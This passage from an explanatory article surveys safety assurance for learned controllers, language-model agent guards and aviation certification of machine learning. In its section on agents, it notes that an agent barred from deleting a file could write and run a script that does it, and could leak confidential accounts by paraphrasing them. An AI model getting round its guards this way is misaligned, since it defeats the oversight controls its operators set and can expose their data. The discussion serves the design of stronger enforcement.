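All these replies assume that engineers can define a safe outcome by positions and distances. Other requirements, such as "don't drive between a parent and a child", depend on facts that no sensor measures, in this case who belongs with whom. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose having large pretrained models translate sensor data into an explicit description of objects and their relations, which conventional software can then check. They acknowledge that the link between sensor data and the concepts in such a description is often incomplete in open surroundings. Even if the rule about parents and children were stated formally, checking it could still depend on a network's guess about who is a parent.

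Several learned systems can also cause a hazard together that none would cause alone. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes this in telephone networks, where one program may raise data speeds while another switches off equipment to save energy. Suppose a link can carry 100 units of traffic and now carries 70. Two controllers each try to add 20, and each one's safety layer correctly calculates that the load would be 90, which is below the limit, but if both act, the load rises to 110 and exceeds it.

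One layer for the whole network could prevent this, but the controllers may come from different companies and can affect each other indirectly. According to Belter and Głąbowski, existing conflict rules often suppress one action, or undo a change after service has deteriorated. They propose recording the assumptions behind each approved decision and checking the decision again when one of them changes. In the example, the second controller's approval would lapse as soon as the first added its traffic. So far they have outlined an architecture but reported no experiments.

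Updates cause a different problem. The proof of a GPS monitor or a lidar check still holds after the network is retrained, but the table of error rates, the conformal margin and the guard's rules about internal values all describe the old network, so they are no longer valid evidence for the one in use.

Small changes in training can greatly affect a controller's performance. Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet twice with the same settings and number of images, varying only how the software chose the conditions to photograph. One version left the runway in 3.9% of runs and the other in 0.6%. The better version still had trouble at the crossing runway. Zheng and colleagues suggest keeping a versioned specification that changes along with the model, its training data and its operating conditions. A regulator can use it to identify which evidence is out of date, but someone still has to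 produce new evidence.

### Agents that act through software

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by choosing actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Every action passes through a tool, so a safety layer between the model and its tools can check each one before it runs. AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun presented in 2025, enforces rules at this point. Each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can require the user's approval before the agent deletes a file outside its project folder. The rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe executions by code-writing agents and added only milliseconds of delay.

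This shows that enforcement is practical, but not that the rules are complete, and a layer that misses up to one unsafe action in ten is far from proven safe. The layer's position also matters, because an agent forbidden to delete a file could write a script that deletes it and then ask to run the script. No program can predict what every possible script will do. The operating system can block the deletion itself, whichever program attempts it, so a rule enforced there can be proved to hold.

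A simple layer can enforce spending limits, network restrictions and file permissions, but confidentiality is harder to enforce. The layer can stop an agent from attaching a company's accounts to an email, but the agent could summarise them in its own words, and no simple test on the text recognises every summary. The backup is also less dependable than it looks. Refusing an action is easy, but stopping halfway through a transfer of customer records may leave them in a worse state than finishing would, and nobody can recall an email once someone has read it.

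David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more ambitious programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the model. NASA's proof for the Simplex pattern already has this form, with a few equations of motion as its world model and a distance from a wall as its specification.

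The main objection is that no adequate world model exists for most of what a general agent does. A proof that an email is harmless, for example, would need a model of how its readers will react. Defenders can answer that the model only needs to bound events, not predict them, just as a shield is built to guard against the worst outcome its model allows. That works when the bounds are tight, as with how hard a vehicle can brake. But a person who reads an email might do almost anything, so a verifier whose model allowed for every reaction would have to reject every email.

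Work on aircraft taxiing suggests that such models are far off. Even for one aircraft following a painted line, researchers have had to describe the camera's view with measured error rates or a trained model, and they could test those descriptions but not prove them. As of October 2026, Zheng and colleagues still presented assuring large pretrained models in physical systems as a research agenda. They propose keeping such models from controlling the machine directly and checking their outputs independently wherever someone can formally specify a correct output. For an agent that works through software, these checks can cover a payment limit but not the advice the agent gives a customer.

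## What aviation authorities accept as evidence

By late 2026, neither the European nor the US aviation authority had a binding technical rule specifically for machine learning on board aircraft. The general rules still apply, so an applicant has to show that a system performs its intended function and creates no unacceptable hazard. The authorities have not yet settled what evidence can show this for a learned component.

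Sources on what evidence is acceptable differ in weight. An authority can propose a rule, publish guidance on what it expects, or agree with one applicant on the evidence needed for one product. Industry committees also write standards. These help an applicant most once an authority accepts them as a means of compliance, which is a recognised way of showing that a design meets a rule.

### Learning assurance

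The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its guidance on learning assurance, the planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The evidence therefore concerns the data and the training. The trained component must also meet its requirements, cope with inputs it has not seen, and tolerate small disturbances. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) compares this guidance with American practice from the viewpoint of two helicopter makers and an avionics company.

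Conventional development follows a V, in which engineers work down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, then back up through tests of the code, the system and the aircraft. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes the shape a W. At the middle peak, developers test the trained model on a workstation before converting it for the aircraft's computer.

Dmitriev and colleagues followed a W-shaped process for their runway-sign network. The table compares their evidence with what EASA expects, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it.

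| Step | Evidence EASA expects | Runway-sign network |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Performance targets and conditions of use | 95% precision in normal light and clear visibility |
| Data | Correctly labelled data that represent the conditions of use | 500 simulator images (55% for training, 15% for tuning, 30% for testing) and about 50 real ones |
| Training | A record that links each model version to its data and settings | Version control and recorded settings |
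| Test of the trained model | Results on independent data, a numerical bound on generalisation, tests of robustness | Precision above 99%, no bound, tests in poor light and with text that was not a sign |
| Conversion for the aircraft's computer | A demonstration that conversion does not degrade the model | Left out |

The test result is weaker evidence than it looks. The network at first did worse on the test images than on the tuning images, so the team studied its mistakes, corrected the causes and tested again until it passed. The usual causes were too few training images for some condition and badly placed labels. This is sensible engineering, but it let the test set guide the training, so the two are no longer fully independent. There were also only 50 real images, too few to show that the network meets its requirement of missing at most 5% of signs. Even if each image showed one sign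 and the network found them all, by the 3/N bound it could still miss up to about 6% of real signs.

In poor light, the network passed the robustness tests if it either identified the sign or reported nothing. That is harmless if the network only triggers a voice that reads signs to the pilot. The tests are less suitable for a network that has to brake the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, because reporting nothing is then the dangerous failure.

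Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a network can meet all 11 development and verification objectives they list for level D. Their study left out the three on software architecture, loading the code onto the target computer, and compatibility with that computer, reasoning that conventional methods could handle them. They also did no formal safety assessment, because the network was not part of an aircraft project.

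For level C and above, where structural coverage and low-level requirements are unresolved, they were still evaluating four remedies: redundant networks, new measures of how thoroughly tests exercise a network, random sampling of simulated scenarios, and a run-time check for unusual values inside the network.

This approach depends heavily on a precise description of the operational design domain. The developer can show that an input lay within the conditions the evidence covers, even though they cannot trace the output to a written rule. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies EASA's approach to PYCASX, a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression, and reports a more detailed domain description than earlier work had produced for the same use.

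### Europe's proposals

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts applications into levels by the role that people keep. At Level 0, a system processes information without any link to a decision. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are separate from design assurance levels.

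EASA published its first formal rule proposal for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on trustworthiness, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general specifications to individual areas of aviation, but neither proposal binds applicants yet.

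EASA's concept papers are guidance that shows what the agency expects while it writes the rules. The second issue, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason from explicit knowledge) and Level 3, including operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). Reinforcement learning is the most relevant addition here because many learned controllers are trained with it.

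The additions widen what EASA will discuss, but approvals have started with a much narrower range. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only components trained by offline supervised learning, that is, on labelled examples before the system enters service. It will also accept no learned items at level A or B.

### Credit for a monitor or backup

Can a safety layer bring a learned controller below that limit? Bezzecchi and colleagues list run-time monitors among the methods EASA is exploring as possible means of compliance. EASA also expects extra safety measures where developers cannot fully explain a model's internal logic. But it does not lower a learned component's assurance level simply because the component is part of a larger system, and the component must meet its assigned level in full.

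This leaves open how engineers may initially assign the level. In Rushby's example, developers build a level A function to level C and guard it with a level A monitor. A learned component in that role would fall within EASA's limit if EASA accepted the division, but not if EASA gave the component the level of the whole function, however good the monitor is. The rule against lowering a component's level because it is part of a larger system could support either reading, because an independent monitor is a more specific reason for a lower level than simply being part of a system.

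Proposed Issue 03 may go further for Level 3. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises its opening chapters, describes an independent "operational oversight system" that would do the work of a human supervisor. This resembles a monitor with a backup, though the post gives no criteria for approving one. The post also describes a one-level reduction in required assurance for systems that make operations safer overall. An EASA board would decide each case, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. It would depend on the function's benefit, so adding a monitor would not be enough to qualify. This is a second-hand account of a proposal, and the final terms may differ.

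EASA argues in its 2026 paper that a tool an approved organisation uses on the ground may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on unverified output for safety, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The same principle applies to a safety layer, but an engineer on the ground can take a week to check an output, while a monitor in flight has to finish in milliseconds.

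### The joint industry standard

Since 2019, a joint committee of companies, authorities and universities has worked on a standard that could make learning assurance ordinary practice. SAE International calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Older papers also cite it as AS6983. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, describes the seventh draft.

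The draft treats the learned part as a "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models together with the data processing they need. Developers assure the constituent as a single unit. It can contain several pieces of software and hardware or form part of one piece. Existing standards still govern the aircraft, the system and the conventional software around it, so the new process applies only within the constituent.

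The first issue covers only models up to assurance level C that learn offline from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. It leaves out human factors and information security. Training a network to copy a collision avoidance table is an eligible method if the network's assurance level is C or lower. The first issue does not cover controllers trained by reinforcement learning, even at level D.

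The committee also treats a deployed model as software that either qualifies or doesn't, possibly with known problems on record. In its view, safety depends on the model reaching performance thresholds with an accepted amount of error in service.

The committee received about 1,800 comments on SAE's first ballot. In August 2025 it aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but in October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027, and the committee expects a second issue of the standard to cover the subject.

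### The American position

The FAA starts with specific applications and expects general standards to follow. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* keeps existing safety requirements and methods except where they prove inadequate. The roadmap is a plan and creates no new rules. The designer remains responsible for the system, whatever it has learned. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt, and wants a different assurance method for each. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the first approvals will be for fixed models in less critical uses.

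The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assurance of machine-learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". According to the trade site Unmanned Airspace, the agency planned a policy statement for late 2024 that would ask applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a certification path early. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on any subject.

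For novel technology, the FAA and an applicant use an issue paper to record how a particular product can meet the rules. An applicant could propose ASTM F3269, the run-time assurance standard, as part of such an agreement. The FAA does not appear to have published a notice accepting F3269 as a general means of compliance.

The FAA does accept other ASTM standards in this way. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reports that the agency has accepted F3264-25, a specification for small aeroplanes, as a means of compliance for 65 sections of the rules. The article describes provisions on matters such as stalls, structures, batteries and lightning, but does not mention run-time assurance. Manufacturers may still propose other means of compliance if the FAA agrees to them.

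Research has gone further than policy. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a report in the US Department of Transportation's library, covers work from 2021 to 2024 and assesses run-time assurance as one way to reduce the risk of learned components. Such reports can inform the FAA's decisions, but an applicant cannot cite them as accepted practice.

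### From agreed evidence to approval

Collins Aerospace has taken a neural network through the issue paper process. Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot, who decides whether to follow them. The function uses a compact network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins and the FAA chose a level D function so that they could work out the new kinds of evidence without exposing flights to much risk.

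Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company submitted an explanation of the network's design and operational design domain, the origin of the data, the training procedure, and the test results against the requirements. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out the means of compliance for this function under several technical standard orders, which it uses to approve equipment. The issue paper settles what evidence the FAA will accept, but a finished product must still be approved.

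The Collins network is easier to check than the runway-sign network because it replaces an existing algorithm. Engineers should be able to run that algorithm on any number of new inputs and compare its answers with the network's, whereas every new runway image needs a correct label. Neither case shows how to meet the objectives that begin at level C, and both rely on a pilot who can ignore the network's output.

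*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) attempts the highest assurance level, DAL A, using Overarching Properties, an alternative to a fixed list of objectives. The applicant argues that the stated behaviour is the behaviour people need, that the implementation matches it, and that anything extra in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. The third property serves the purpose of traceability, so it is likely to be the hardest to establish for a network. The system in the report is an example for developing the method, so the argument has not been tested in a product approval.

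The FAA's roadmap describes the risk models in ACAS X as products of machine learning. By that definition, the FAA's order for ACAS Xa means an authority has already approved a learned function for use in flight. However, ACAS X uses a fixed table computed from an explicit model, so its approval is good evidence that an authority can accept an optimised policy but weak evidence that one would accept a network trained on examples.

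The public record includes forecasts of approvals for neural networks, but no completed approval. In its 2020 roadmap, EASA expected no certification before 2025. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported that EASA's framework would allow a first Level 1 certification in 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named a system that warns of a runway overrun as the likely first candidate, followed by one that detects other aircraft.

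EASA's September 2026 paper lists its recent guidance, research and rule proposal but mentions no approved system, though one could exist without being listed. The first approvals are expected to cover functions that inform or warn the crew, with the pilot rather than an automatic backup controller as the main safeguard. EASA cautions that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, so applicants will also have to show that the pilot has the training, warning and means to override the system.
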